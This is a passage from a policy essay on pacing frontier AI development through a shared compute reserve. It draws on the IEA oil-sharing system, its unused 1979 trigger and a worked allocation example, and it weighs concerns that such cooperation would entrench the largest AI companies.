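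A compute pool could use the same method if officials prepared the plans in advance. American shipping companies already have a standing section 708 agreement under which they promise ships for military emergencies and get priority for peacetime defence cargo. An emergency reserve of compute would suit this model. To use it for a lasting cap on capabilities research, officials would have to explain why slower AI served national defence and why a less restrictive measure wouldn't work. An administration that shared Ferguson's suspicion of an exemption might refuse to sponsor the cap. Even if it agreed, a company could withdraw once its rivals were close to overtaking it.

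### How the oil-sharing system worked

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a precedent with more authority. After the Arab oil embargo of 1973, 16 countries signed a treaty in which they promised to keep oil reserves and, in an emergency, to cut consumption and share the remaining oil. The sharing system combined company data, an allocation formula and an antitrust defence.

The treaty required governments to make oil companies provide information, including data on stocks and supplies. American law generally required the government to hide companies' identities in sensitive data it sent to the agency, but allowed more detail in an emergency. The Energy Policy and Conservation Act of 1975 gave companies a defence if they followed an approved agreement to put the system into effect. As with FEMA's agreement, officials had to monitor the companies' meetings.

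The formula applied when the group lost at least 7% of its normal supply. Each country would first cut its consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the loss reached 12%. The countries would cover the rest of the shortage from reserves, roughly in proportion to their normal net imports. This calculation set each country's supply right. Countries with more oil than their supply right had to give some up, and those with less could receive some.

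Take an invented group that loses 10% of its oil. Country A produces half of what it uses, while B and C import everything:

| Units of oil per day | A | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal consumption | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Consumption after the 7% cut | 93 | 55.8 | 37.2 | 186 |
| Drawn from own reserves | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 6 |
| Supply right | 91 | 53.4 | 35.6 | 180 |
| Oil actually available | 98 | 50 | 32 | 180 |
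| Gives up or receives | gives 7 | receives 3.4 | receives 3.6 | |

Oil companies would first try to move the seven units by changing their own deliveries or making voluntary offers, which industry experts would help the IEA match. If that failed, governments could order the transfers. Under the treaty, the system would start once the IEA's staff found that the shortage had reached the threshold, unless a special majority of members voted to stop it. A single country that lost more than 7% could also ask for help, but it had to absorb the first 7% itself.

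### Why nobody used the formula in 1979

The Iranian revolution was the first serious test. Iran's production fell from more than 5 million barrels a day in the autumn of 1978 to almost nothing in January 1979. Saudi Arabia and other countries produced more, so the net loss to the world was only about 4%, and the group never reached its 7% threshold. In March, members promised to cut their demand for oil by about 5%. Each government could choose its own measures, and many did too little.

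Sweden asked for help because it believed its own loss exceeded 7%. But Swedish price controls had also encouraged companies to sell their oil elsewhere, so it was unclear how much of the shortage other countries should have to make up. The IEA didn't activate the formula. Companies and governments had meanwhile rushed to build stocks in case things got worse. The United States subsidised heating oil imports, which annoyed European countries competing for the same supplies. Oil prices more than doubled between late 1978 and 1980.

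The IEA therefore had data, a formula and legal protection, but it had prepared for a much larger physical shortage than the one that occurred. A smaller loss of supply and a lot of fear were enough to cause a crisis. A compute pool that could act only when a shortage passed a fixed threshold might fail in the same way. Developers could sign up for chips they didn't need while the shortage stayed just below the threshold. A lower threshold would help, but members would then have to share more often.

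The agency later relied on more flexible measures. In January 1991, at the start of the Gulf War, its members made 2.5 million barrels a day available, mostly from reserves, without using the formula. The experience of 1979 is stronger evidence against the trigger than against the formula, which was never tested. It also does not show whether governments would have enforced the transfers against companies that resisted.

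### Would cooperation protect the largest companies?

Critics of an antitrust exemption think the leading developers would use it to protect themselves from competition. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller AI company, objected that a few powerful labs from one country would set the limits for everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. AI Central notes that a company that helps write a safety test can influence when a competitor's model passes it. The largest companies also own stakes in one another (Microsoft owns about 27% of OpenAI), so they may compete less fiercely than they seem to.

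In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to delay pollution controls. The companies had presented the programme as a way to solve the smog problem faster. They settled without admitting guilt, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

A compute pool would give incumbents another way to exclude competitors. If the leading developers and their cloud companies lent idle chips only to one another, a startup might find none left to rent. A coordinator could also define safety research in a way that favoured work its members already did.

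Supporters reply that limits can be restricted to the strongest models. A post archived by The Code, apparently written by Amodei, argues that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. It points out that California's SB 53 exempts companies below a size threshold, and says that Anthropic's preferred form of pacing wouldn't constrain developers that are still catching up. By this argument, a slowdown would reduce the leaders' advantage.

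That is a good reply to the claim that any cap protects incumbents, because a cap that binds only the leaders lets others close the gap. But the exemption for smaller companies would have to continue as they approached the frontier and began to threaten the leaders. The exemption also doesn't answer the objection about chips, since a startup free to train a larger model still needs chips to train it on. A pool could reduce this problem by admitting any qualified developer on published terms and letting owners rent chips to outsiders. The startup would probably also want someone other than its largest competitors to decide whether it qualified.
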